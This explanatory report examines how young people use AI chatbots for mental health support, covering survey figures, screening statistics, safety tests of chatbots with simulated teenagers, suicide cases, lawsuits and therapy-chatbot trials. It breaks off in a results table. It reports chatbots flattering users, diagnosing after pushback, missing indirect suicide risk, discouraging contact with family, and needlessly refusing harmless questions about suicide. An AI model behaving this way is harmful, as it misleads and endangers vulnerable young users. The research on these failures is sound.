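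The growth was concentrated among minors. Use among 18- to 21-year-olds hardly changed, from 22.2 to 24.1 percent, though the earlier survey included only 147 people of that age. By the same arithmetic, use among 12- to 17-year-olds rose from about 8 percent to 16, or to 14 if the mix of ages had stayed the same. This change matters more to parents than the headline figure, even if many of the new users have tried it only once or twice.

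### Who asks chatbots for advice

McBain and colleagues report differences between groups as odds ratios. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Among young people who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, 27.7 percent had asked a chatbot for advice, so the odds were 27.7 to 72.3, or 0.38. The overall figures imply that about 16.9 percent of the others had, so their odds were 0.20. The odds ratio is 0.38 divided by 0.20, or about 1.9.

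The first group was about 1.6 times as likely to have used a chatbot (27.7 percent against 16.9 percent). The odds ratio of 1.9 is higher because odds ratios exaggerate differences unless the thing being measured is rare. An *adjusted* odds ratio compares people who are alike in the other characteristics the researchers recorded, which here were sex, age, race and ethnicity, region, and whether they lived in a metropolitan area. The adjusted odds ratio for physicians was 1.89, almost the same as the unadjusted one.

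| Group | Compared with | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Male | 2.10 | 1.36–3.23 |
| Aged 15–17 | Aged 12–14 | 2.84 | 1.53–5.28 |
| Aged 18–21 | Aged 12–14 | 3.65 | 1.98–6.74 |
| Race or ethnicity "other" | White | 2.50 | 1.22–5.13 |
| Had spoken with a physician | Had not | 1.89 | 1.18–3.03 |
| Metropolitan area | Elsewhere | 1.09 | 0.57–2.08 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference, so an interval that includes 1, like the one for metropolitan areas, is compatible with no difference. The intervals are wide because only 184 people in these comparisons had used a chatbot for advice. Among those users, the odds of asking for advice at least monthly were more than five times as high for Black respondents as for White respondents, but that estimate is based on only 16 Black users, and its interval runs from 1.44 to 20.66.

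The result for physicians suggests that chatbots do not mainly serve young people who have no contact with health care. The most likely explanation is that troubled young people look for help in several places. This fits the data from *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, for which Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) studied 24,132 secondary school and college students in England. They found 662 who had used AI for mental health support in the past year. Of these, 92.1 percent had also received some other kind of support, and 46.1 percent had used formal services. Students with more symptoms of depression and anxiety were more likely to have used AI for support, as were those who had harmed themselves or often felt lonely. However, AI was the only support for 52 students, and adults are unlikely to notice them.

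Chatbots may also make some young people's mental health worse. The JED Foundation, a youth mental health charity, found that students who used AI when distressed were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts. Its vice president of research, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data cannot show whether the AI use or the mental health problems came first. In the same NPR story, the psychologist Anne Maheux pointed to preliminary evidence that each influences the other.

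### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of the share of young people who use AI for emotional or mental health support range from 3 to 57 percent, depending on the survey.

| Source | Respondents | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students in England, mostly aged 11–18 | Past year | AI as a source of mental health support | 2.7% |
| McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI* | US teens aged 13–17 | Ever | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
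| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* | Nearly 11,000 aged 13–17 in England and Wales | Not given | Mental health support from a chatbot | About 25% |
| University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) | 2,020 of its own students | Past six months | Mental health support from generative AI | About 25% |
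| Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17 | Ever | Discussing feelings or personal problems with any AI | About 32% |
| EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026), on the JED survey | 5,560 students at 21 US schools | Not given | Turning to AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | 57% |

The widest gap within one country is between the 2.7 percent in England and the 25 percent in England and Wales. Age explains little of it. More than half of the students in the 2.7 percent survey were between 11 and 14, but in the RAND data older teenagers were only about twice as likely as younger ones to have asked for advice. The period the questions covered should not matter much either, because few teenagers can have used these chatbots for support and then stopped more than a year before. The surveys may have taken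 place at different times, and the students in the 2.7 percent survey answered between February and May 2025, when fewer young people were using chatbots this way.

Okechukwu and colleagues offer a more convincing reason. Their questionnaire was about getting support for mental health, and AI appeared in a list with websites, school staff and specialist services. Most other researchers begin with AI and ask what people use it for. A girl who has asked ChatGPT how to make up with a friend might not think of that conversation when she sees AI in a list of mental health services, but would remember it if asked whether she had ever discussed a personal problem with AI. So 2.7 percent may be a fair estimate of how many students regard AI as a source of mental health care, but it may undercount those who have confided in it.

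Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, used some of the broadest wording in its survey. Among children who used AI, 37 percent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32 percent of all the children surveyed, because 14 percent did not use AI. The survey's definition of AI included the summaries that appear above search results, so a child who typed a worry into Google might have counted. Among AI users, the share was 29 percent at ages 9 to 12, 39 percent at 13 to 15 and 48 percent at 16 and 17. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

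Estimates can differ even between surveys by the same organization. In March 2026, 58 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds told Common Sense Media that they had used a chatbot. In its next survey, which began at the end of April, the figure was 49 percent, according to EconoTimes. The share of children who have *ever* used a chatbot can't fall by 9 points in a few weeks, so the difference must come from the samples or the questions. The later survey was about media use in general, and *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) presents its AI results alongside figures for children's free time. Some children may therefore have left out chatbots they had used only at school.

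The JED figure of 57 percent is the least useful for estimating national rates. All 21 schools were enrolled in the foundation's own programs, and the question included feeling stressed or overwhelmed, as nearly all students do at exam time. Among the same students, the share was 28 percent for relationship or problem-solving advice and 12 percent for friendship or companionship.

The Pew and RAND surveys are the best guide to American teenagers, because both used randomly recruited panels and asked plainly about support or advice. They were conducted within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, and the difference between Pew's 12 percent and RAND's 16 percent for minors could be due to chance. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 16 percent of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation. Both estimates for support or advice may be slightly low, because the researchers reached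 minors through their parents, and teenagers who think a parent might see their answers have a reason to say no. The English students answered anonymously at school, so this problem cannot explain why their rate was so much lower.

### What "helpful" can mean

In the RAND survey, 91.7 percent of users rated the advice as helpful, with 25.0 percent choosing "very helpful" and 66.7 percent choosing "somewhat helpful". The only other choice was "not helpful", so users without a strong opinion had to lean one way, and most people are probably reluctant to call free advice useless. The English students could also choose "neither helpful nor unhelpful", and 31.4 percent did, while 55.9 percent chose "helpful" and 12.8 percent chose "unhelpful". The two groups differ in other ways, but the lack of a neutral option in the RAND survey probably explains much of the gap.

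A favorable rating shows that the user felt the conversation was worth having, which matters to someone who is upset late at night. But a rating isn't enough to tell whether the advice was sound or whether the chatbot caused any improvement. People tend to ask for help when they feel worst, so many would improve by the next day whatever reply they got.

Bad advice can be pleasant to receive, so the 12-year-old who is afraid of school might well rate a suggestion to stay home as very helpful. McBain and colleagues themselves caution that high ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. One young user in the Surgo Health survey described this tendency: "It didn't challenge me. It just tells me what I want to hear."

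Other answers suggest that users' enthusiasm has limits. Okechukwu and colleagues found that 63.2 percent of the students who had used AI for support wanted more support of some kind. Many of them were in considerable distress and might have wanted more help whatever they had tried, so this isn't evidence that the chatbots failed. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 5 percent of children would choose a chatbot first to discuss their feelings or personal problems, while 56 percent would choose a trusted adult and 32 percent a friend. The share choosing a chatbot was highest, at 16 percent, among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10.

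### Whom they tell

Of the RAND users, 63.3 percent had told no one that they asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The sample included few users, so the true figure could be 9 points higher or lower. Twenty-eight percent had told a friend, and 16.4 percent had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. The users who had not told a trusted adult, about five in six, make up roughly 16 percent of all young people.

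Young people who didn't tell their parents were not necessarily hiding their chatbot use. More than half of the users hardly ever asked for such advice, and a single exchange about a bad day may not have seemed worth mentioning. Teenagers presumably don't tell their parents about most of their conversations with friends either. Many of the users were also 18 or older and had no particular reason to tell their parents. The survey had no question about why people kept quiet, and McBain and colleagues know of no comparable figures on how many young people tell their parents about therapy with a human, so it is hard to judge whether 63 percent is unusually high.

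Contact with a physician made no detectable difference to disclosure. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.01, but the interval (0.43 to 2.35) is compatible with a sizable effect in either direction. Clinicians may therefore not know what a chatbot has told their patients. In a small study of first-year psychology students, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 35 of the 42 chatbot users who were or had been in treatment had not told their therapist. But half of the 42 had finished treatment, and some of them may have started using chatbots only afterwards.

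Children often don't tell adults about bad experiences, too. Common Sense Media found that 17 percent of those who used chatbots had seen one produce something they felt was not OK or not meant for someone their age. Of that group, a third had told a trusted adult about the most recent time, and 53 percent had not.

### What parents know

In Pew's survey of teenagers and their own parents, 64 percent of the teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51 percent of the parents thought their teen did. Most of the parents who did not know their teen used chatbots were probably unsure rather than mistaken. McClain and colleagues report that only 18 percent of parents said their teen did not use them, half the share of teenagers who said they did not.

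This 13-point gap covers chatbot use of any kind, including homework. Pew did not ask parents whether their teen used chatbots for emotional support, where the gap could easily be proportionally larger. A parent can see a teen using a chatbot for homework at the kitchen table, but a conversation about loneliness is more likely to happen in a bedroom. Emotional support is also the one use that most parents in the survey would not accept, which gives teens a reason to keep it private.

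About four in ten parents told Pew that they had never talked with their teen about chatbots. Similarly, 44 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds in the Common Sense Media survey said that no parent or guardian had talked to them about using AI safely. Such talks were more common in families where the child already used AI (59 percent, against 36 percent where the child did not), so some parents may raise the subject only after use has begun. McClain and colleagues found that 56 percent of parents in higher-income households had talked with their teen about chatbots, compared with 43 percent in households earning less than $30,000. Neither survey asked whether emotional use came up, and a parent who has had the talk may still know nothing about it.

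## Whether a chatbot can recognise what is wrong

The parents in the Harvard survey were most concerned about accurate diagnosis. Recognising what is wrong with a child involves at least three tasks, and a chatbot could be good at one and poor at another.

Screening is a quick check of many people to find those who may need a closer look. The usual tool is a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 is a common threshold for a positive result. In *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot ask 132 adults these questions and clarify them where necessary.

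Diagnosis means working out which disorder, if any, explains a particular person's symptoms. A questionnaire score doesn't show whether a 14-year-old who sleeps badly and can't concentrate is depressed, is anxious, has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or just stays up on the phone until three in the morning.

Detecting immediate danger means judging whether someone may come to serious harm within hours or days. It doesn't require a diagnosis, but it leaves the least room for error. General-purpose chatbots have to do this even if their makers didn't intend it, because a teenager can mention suicide while talking about homework.

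### What a clinician has to go on

In research, and sometimes in clinics, psychiatrists diagnose children using an interview called the K-SADS. It is designed for ages 6 to 18 and covers a fixed set of disorders, but the interviewer can follow up on the answers. According to *Rates of Depression in Children and Adolescents With ADHD*, a review of studies that mostly used this interview, the diagnosis typically combines the child's account with the parents'. Some researchers also collected ratings from teachers. The clinician can watch the child too, and may notice that she speaks very slowly or looks at her mother before each answer.

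These sources often disagree. Ignashina, Bondaronek and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors*, encountered such disagreements when they labeled symptoms in the medical notes of patients aged 15 to 17. If a caregiver reported that a patient was not eating enough, they recorded low appetite, whatever the patient said. If a patient had missed weeks of school but denied having trouble going, they still recorded that trouble. They also found that teenagers struggled to describe feelings such as guilt, which rarely appeared in the notes unless a clinician had asked.

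A general-purpose chatbot usually has only what the child types. The 12-year-old who is afraid of being laughed at might tell it about her stomach aches but leave out the nine days of school she has missed. Her mother and teacher know about the absences, but neither is in the conversation. A purpose-built program could send them questionnaires, but this would take away the privacy that draws some teenagers to chatbots.

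Language models can assess many psychiatric symptoms from text alone. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews and rated 100 possible symptoms and signs. The researchers compared the ratings with those of an expert panel and of 108 mostly early-career clinicians, who had watched the interviews on video. The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched the experts on 72 percent of items, scoring higher than about 64 percent of the clinicians. The models more often marked an item "not assessable", especially when it depended on seeing the patient, which is reasonable given that they had only transcripts.

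But the models in that study did not have to conduct the interviews. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes choosing informative questions as harder and less studied than interpreting evidence that someone else has gathered. In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients that reveal a symptom only when asked the right question. Models whose final diagnoses were about equally accurate differed substantially in how well they questioned the patient and whether they had gathered enough evidence. A model can therefore do well on a written case and still learn little from a teenager who gives short answers like "idk, fine".

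### How a fairly accurate test can be mostly wrong

A screening test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models had a sensitivity of 84 to 93 percent and a specificity of 80 to 96 percent for depression and anxiety in adults.

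The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on how common the condition is, so those figures may be less reassuring than they sound. In the hypothetical example below, a program with a sensitivity and specificity of 85 percent checks 1,000 teenagers, of whom 150 are depressed and 20 are in immediate danger.

| Illustrative result per 1,000 teenagers | Depression (150 affected) | Immediate danger (20 affected) |
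|---|---|---|
| Affected and flagged | about 128 | 17 |
| Affected but missed | about 22 | 3 |
| Unaffected but flagged | about 128 | 147 |
| Unaffected and cleared | about 722 | 833 |
| Share of positive results that are wrong | 50% | 90% |

The program is equally accurate in both columns. There are simply far more teenagers who are not in danger than teenagers who are, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the real cases do. If p is the share of people affected, the share of positive results that are right is

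sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

For depression this gives 50 percent, and for immediate danger about 10 percent.

The assumption that 150 in 1,000 teenagers are depressed is on the high side. Ignashina and colleagues cite estimates that 10 to 15 percent of young people in the United States have depressive symptoms at a given time, and that about 8 percent of adolescents have major depression. If 80 in 1,000 were depressed, two-thirds of the positive results would be wrong.

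Teenagers who confide in a chatbot are probably more troubled than average, so a larger share of the alarms would be real. If 100 of the 1,000 were in danger, about six in ten alarms would be false instead of nine in ten. Raising the specificity to 99 percent would help much more, leaving only about 10 false alarms alongside the 17 real ones.

A program that flags fewer healthy people usually misses more ill ones. One study that Morales Gil and colleagues reviewed used an older version of ChatGPT to look for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in accounts written by new mothers. ChatGPT correctly identified 99 percent of the mothers without PTSD, but only 20 percent of those who had it.

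How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. Asking a teenager whether she is safe takes a few seconds. Calling her parents or the emergency services could frighten her family and might teach her not to mention such feelings again. A sensible system would therefore use a low threshold for asking a question and a much higher one for calling somebody. For depression, a positive screen should lead to an interview with a clinician, who can sort the real cases from the others, but a child using a chatbot alone may never get that interview.

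### The evidence on diagnosing minors

Very little research tests whether chatbots can diagnose children. In *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)*, Yaacob, Doheir and colleagues (2026) searched six databases for studies of people aged 24 and under and found 19 that met their criteria. Only four of these were limited to people aged 17 or under. The reviewers found no fully randomized trial of a diagnostic chatbot in anyone under 18. They did find a randomized trial of a body-image chatbot in 13- to 18-year-olds, but that chatbot delivered an intervention, not a diagnosis.

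A randomized trial could show whether children end up better off when a chatbot helps to assess them. Researchers could also measure a chatbot's sensitivity and specificity by giving every teenager both a chatbot assessment and an independent interview with a clinician, then comparing the results. The review includes little of this work either. Four of its studies tested AI tools for screening, and the only one that used a large language model enrolled only adults. The review may have missed some work because it covers only English-language articles up to the end of 2025. The adult review by Morales Gil and colleagues does not fill the gap, because they excluded anyone under 18.

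The study of patients aged 15 to 17 comes closer, although the models read clinicians' notes rather than talking to patients. Ignashina and colleagues tested three models that a hospital could run on its own computers, using 85 notes about 22 patients. Llama 3 found 90 percent of the symptoms recorded in the notes but also reported many that were not there. Of the symptoms FLAN-T5 reported, 78 percent were correct, but it missed more than Llama 3 did. The models are small or old by current standards, and 22 patients is a very small sample. The researchers recommend using such models to find passages for a clinician to read, not to make the diagnosis.

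Young people may also be harder to diagnose from text. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, tested several models on the records of 9,923 hospital admissions and found them less accurate for adolescents and young adults.

Chatbots may also miss disorders in teenagers who seem to be managing. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) tested how well models identified psychiatric disorders from patients' own accounts. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 86 percent, depending on the model and the disorder. When a model missed a case of anxiety or PTSD, its written explanation often listed the symptoms correctly but also mentioned that the person was coping, was functioning normally or had supportive friends. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. But if models do discount symptoms for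 these reasons, they could overlook a girl who has panic attacks every week and still gets good grades.

Chatbots have less trouble with general knowledge. In *Assessing large language model responses to pediatric depression FAQs*, three chatbots averaged more than 4 out of 6 for accuracy on common questions about childhood depression. They did worse on medication, disorders that occur together and how the illness is likely to develop. A parent could reasonably ask a chatbot what the symptoms of depression are, but judging whether a particular child has it is much harder.

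### Chatbots that give a diagnosis anyway

Chatbots offer diagnoses even when evidence is lacking. The largest test of this with recent models is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote scenarios about troubled 13- to 17-year-olds, which became 983 variants that differed in how the teenager behaved. A language model played the teenager in short, casual messages, and 18 chatbots replied, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Another model then marked the replies against 22 safety criteria. In half of the 32,555 conversations, the chatbot had a hidden instruction saying that the user was a teenager and that safety came first.

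One criterion was that the chatbot should not diagnose a mental health condition. Even with the hidden instruction, the chatbots broke this rule in 60 percent of the cases where it applied. The markers did not check whether these diagnoses were correct, so the figure does not measure how many were wrong. There may be no correct diagnosis for an invented teenager.

In one conversation, a simulated 16-year-old described nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them and asked whether this was PTSD. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not have the instruction about teenagers, replied that it could not diagnose anyone from a chat and that the answer depended partly on how the teenager felt during the day. The teenager never supplied that information but kept pressing for an answer, and the chatbot eventually replied that PTSD, or something very close to it, was likely.

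When the simulated teenager pushed back against a chatbot's refusal, the failure rate for mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the hidden instruction and 9.9 points with it. A clinician facing the same pushback could arrange another appointment or speak to a parent.

The rule is strict, and some answers that fail it may still help. A teenager who learns that her symptoms sound like depression may be more willing to see a doctor. The danger is greater when the chatbot's answer replaces an appointment, as it might have for the 16-year-old, who did not want to tell a therapist about the nightmares.

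### Recognizing suicide risk

Researchers have studied chatbots' responses to suicide risk much more than their ability to diagnose. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reviewed this work in August 2026. They work for Crisis Text Line, a service that connects people in distress with human counselors by text message, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in how people in crisis seek help. (In the United States, anyone who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988.)

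Chatbots have become much better at responding to explicit statements. When a simulated teenager plainly says that he wants to die, most general-purpose chatbots now provide a crisis line or similar resources. The latest models all score close to 100 percent on some of the standard tests, so those tests are no longer useful for ranking them.

Many of these tests consist of a single direct message written by a researcher. Real teenagers often hint, joke or reveal a little at a time, and chatbots do worse when the signs are indirect or spread over several messages. Each message may look harmless alone, so a program that checks them one by one can miss what a person reading the whole conversation would notice. In one study in the review, 30 percent of the chatbots supported a fictional girl's wish that was a euphemism for suicide. Chatbots also have more trouble with intermediate risk than with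 obviously high or low risk.

The simulated conversations in SAFE-Teen were a better test of this, because they lasted up to 20 exchanges. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots missed 52 percent of cases of indirect suicide risk. The hidden instruction about teenagers did not change this figure, although it reduced failures on all criteria combined from 43.3 to 24.9 percent. The chatbots also failed to respond properly to recent self-harm in about 75 percent of cases, with or without the instruction. A proper response included checking for injury and for suicidal intent.

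Instructing a chatbot not to do a specific thing, such as encourage emotional dependence, seems to work well. Failures of that kind fell from 54 to 15 percent. But an instruction cannot do much when the chatbot doesn't recognise a warning sign.

Some of the chatbots save a written chain of reasoning before they reply, which gives a hint of where things go wrong. In the opening exchange, the reasoning rarely left out a detail that clinicians considered important, but in 30 percent of cases it mentioned the detail without treating it as a safety concern. Recognizing the risk helped little unless the chatbot also planned every necessary step. Replies failed in 66 percent of cases when the reasoning had not identified the risk, 58 percent when it had identified the risk but planned only some of the necessary steps, and 14 percent when it had planned them all. The usual reason for skipping a step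 was that the teenager had refused help. A human counselor would often gently try again at that point.

The chatbots differed widely. The table gives their failure rates for two groups of criteria. Acute harm includes suicide risk, self-harm, abuse and eating disorders. Medical limits include the rules against giving a diagnosis or personal advice about medication.

| Chatbot | Acute harm, no instruction | Acute harm, with instruction | Medical limits, no instruction | Medical limits, with instruction |
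|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 15.4% | 12.7% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high effort (Meta) | 25.6% | 11.3% | 13.9% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 26.5% | 10.5% | 44.3% | 27.7% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 44.4% | 26.7% | 39.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 52.6% | 30.2% | 70.8% | 43.6% |

These rates are higher than the failure rate a teenager would encounter in a single conversation, because each scenario had several variants and a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any of them. In individual conversations without the instruction, Mock and colleagues found failure rates of 20 percent when the teenager accepted outside help and 24 percent when the teenager declined it.

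The marking is also open to question. In a trial run, the automated marker agreed with most of the clinicians on 91 percent of judgments, but the great majority of these were about whether a criterion applied at all. Only 58 were about how well a chatbot had replied, and agreement on those was moderate. The marker was Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the chatbots being tested, and the clinicians often disagreed among themselves. The researchers also tested the models through programming interfaces, so the results don't reflect any extra safeguards in the apps that teenagers use. A different marker could easily change the ranking of two similar chatbots, but a miss rate of about half on indirect suicide risk is too high for the marking alone to explain.

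### Companion chatbots

Zuromski and colleagues report that companion chatbots refer people to crisis services less often than general-purpose chatbots and sometimes respond harmfully even to explicit statements. A likely reason is that makers design companion chatbots to keep users engaged and emotionally attached, while a good response to a crisis may mean referring the user to someone else.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion chatbots with general-purpose ones. Researchers from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research organization FAR.AI tested the public versions of Character.AI, Replika and four general-purpose chatbots. They had a language model play six suicidal people, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The person had suicidal thoughts in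 some conversations and a definite plan in others.

Across all conversations, the companion chatbots fully recognized the risk in 49.4 percent of cases, compared with 92.7 percent for the general-purpose chatbots. When the simulated teenagers had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companions gave an average of 10.6 harmful responses per conversation, and the general-purpose chatbots gave 4.2. Harmful responses ranged from making light of the problem to discouraging contact with other people. Across all six characters, the companions became more harmful on average once the person had a plan.

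A Character.AI personality called "Therapist" was among the worst, giving at least five harmful responses in 92.5 percent of its conversations, compared with 86.7 percent for a personality meant to be a bully. A character's name is therefore no guide to its safety, but a worried 14-year-old might well choose the one called "Therapist".

Grok 4.3, a general-purpose chatbot, recognized the risk in 85 percent of conversations but still gave at least five harmful responses in 82.5 percent of them, a rate similar to that of the companions. That rate was 35.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The tests used characters and slang from Singapore, and a single model marked the results, so the exact numbers may not apply to American teenagers. But the gap between 10 and 92.5 percent is wide enough that the choice of chatbot would probably matter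 a great deal anywhere.

### Needless refusals and false alarms

A chatbot can also be too cautious. Zuromski and colleagues cite an earlier study by Röttger and colleagues, in which many chatbots refused to answer harmless questions about suicide, such as what the word means. A refusal would only irritate a student writing an essay, but a girl who is worried about a friend, or who wants to know whether it is safe to raise the subject, might conclude that nobody wants to hear about it. In another study in the review, only 4 percent of chatbots' replies to questions about suicide contained advice that research supports. The reviewers suggest that developers may have made the chatbots so cautious that they miss chances to help.

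The tests with simulated teenagers provide little evidence about false alarms. None of the 22 criteria in SAFE-Teen penalizes a chatbot for raising the alarm without cause, and all the characters in Liao and colleagues' test were suicidal. Both tests therefore measure something close to sensitivity but not specificity. A chatbot that answered every message with a crisis line number would avoid many of the failures they count, but few teenagers would keep using it. The clinicians who helped with SAFE-Teen struggled to agree on how to balance asking about danger against bringing up worries the teenager did not have.

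It is also unclear whether responses that clinicians approve of do any good. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people over time to see whether talking to a chatbot affected their risk of suicide or their chances of getting treatment. In one interview study of adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none reported contacting a crisis line, even though the chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. However, 3 percent of the adult students in a survey of companion chatbot users said the chatbot had prevented them from attempting suicide. Neither result comes from minors, and people's own accounts cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

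Human services are also an imperfect standard of comparison. Crisis counseling by text reduces distress in the short term, according to the review, but there is too little evidence to say whether it reduces suicidal thoughts or attempts.

### Two deaths and the lawsuits

In 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Zuromski and colleagues write that the chatbot discussed suicide with him at length without encouraging him to talk to his family or a professional. In 2025, a 16-year-old boy who had confided in ChatGPT also died by suicide. They write that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts.

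The review states all this as fact, but its sources are an NPR story about the younger boy's parents and the older boy's family's own foundation, not court findings. Saved conversations can show what a chatbot wrote. It is much harder to establish that its words caused a death, because a teenager may already be in danger when he turns to a chatbot. Two deaths also cannot show how often such conversations harm or help.

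On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states announced new lawsuits against OpenAI that were separate but coordinated (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their complaints allege a range of violations, many of them similar to earlier claims against Meta over social media. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints at about the same time.

One of the private suits concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, accuses OpenAI of causing his death through negligence. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the boy's father says that ChatGPT led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) lists the case as one of 33 coordinated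 suits against the company. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, and when KQED published its report on December 1, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

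## Whether chatbot treatment works, and for whom it has been tested

In the Harvard survey, parents who expected AI to do about as well as a human professional, or better, were more comfortable with AI treatment for their children. Researchers have tested that expectation fairly often in adults but hardly at all in children, and most of the programs they have tried with teenagers work quite differently from ChatGPT.

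### How a trial measures an effect

Many depressed people feel better after two months without treatment, so a trial needs a comparison group, ideally one assigned at random. Suppose the average score on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, falls from 15 to 9 among people who use a chatbot and from 15 to 12 among people who don't. The chatbot then accounts for 3 points of the 6-point drop among its users.

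The simplest comparison group is a waitlist control, which gets nothing during the study and the treatment afterwards. This is a lenient test because people on the list know they are missing out, and some may put off looking for other help while they wait. An active control gets something else during the study, such as a self-help book, group therapy or a different chatbot. This is a harder test because people in both groups have something to do and a reason to hope, so a chatbot that outperforms a waitlist may still be no better than a self-help book.

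Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standardized mean difference:

(average of the comparison group − average of the treated group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If it is 6 points, the 3-point advantage above becomes 0.5.

A difference of 0.35 standard deviations, which is typical for chatbots, means that a randomly chosen treated person does better than a randomly chosen untreated one about 60 percent of the time. (For bell-shaped scores, this is the standard normal probability below 0.35/√2.) If the treatment did nothing, the figure would be 50 percent. The 60 percent is not a recovery rate. The standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is often around 5 in these studies, so a difference of 0.35 is a little less than 2 points. For example, a patient might go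 from having trouble sleeping nearly every day to having it on several days, with every other symptom unchanged.

### Therabot

Dartmouth's trial of Therabot, published in March 2025, was the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The team advertised on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, then randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. For four weeks the app prompted its users to talk about how they felt, and for another four they could keep using it without prompts.

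Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent in users with depression and 31 percent in users with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 percent in the eating disorder group. These percentages measure change from the start of the trial, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. Therabot users also improved more than the waitlist group for all three conditions, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The trial divided 210 people among three conditions and two groups, with only about 35 in each, so the estimates for single conditions are rough.

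Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, called the results comparable to those of standard cognitive therapy with an outpatient provider. The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so he was comparing his participants with people in other studies. People who answer an advertisement for a chatbot are probably more willing than most to confide in one. Participants used the chatbot for an average of six hours, which Dartmouth equates to about eight therapy sessions.

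The researchers also monitored Therabot's conversations and were ready to step in if a participant was in danger or the program gave poor advice, which happened, though not often. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". The trial therefore supports using a chatbot supervised by clinicians, and teenagers don't get that supervision when they download a chatbot from an app store.

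### The 2026 trials

In a much larger trial published in April 2026, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues tested Kai, an app that combines guided exercises from several kinds of therapy with free conversation. They assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel (average age 23) to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist. At the end, Kai's users scored 2.15 points lower than the waitlist group on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.99 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression scale. Post-traumatic stress symptoms did not differ among the groups.

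The group averages are less encouraging. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) published them in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, which covers 977 students in what appears to be the same trial.

| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Depression before | Depression after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
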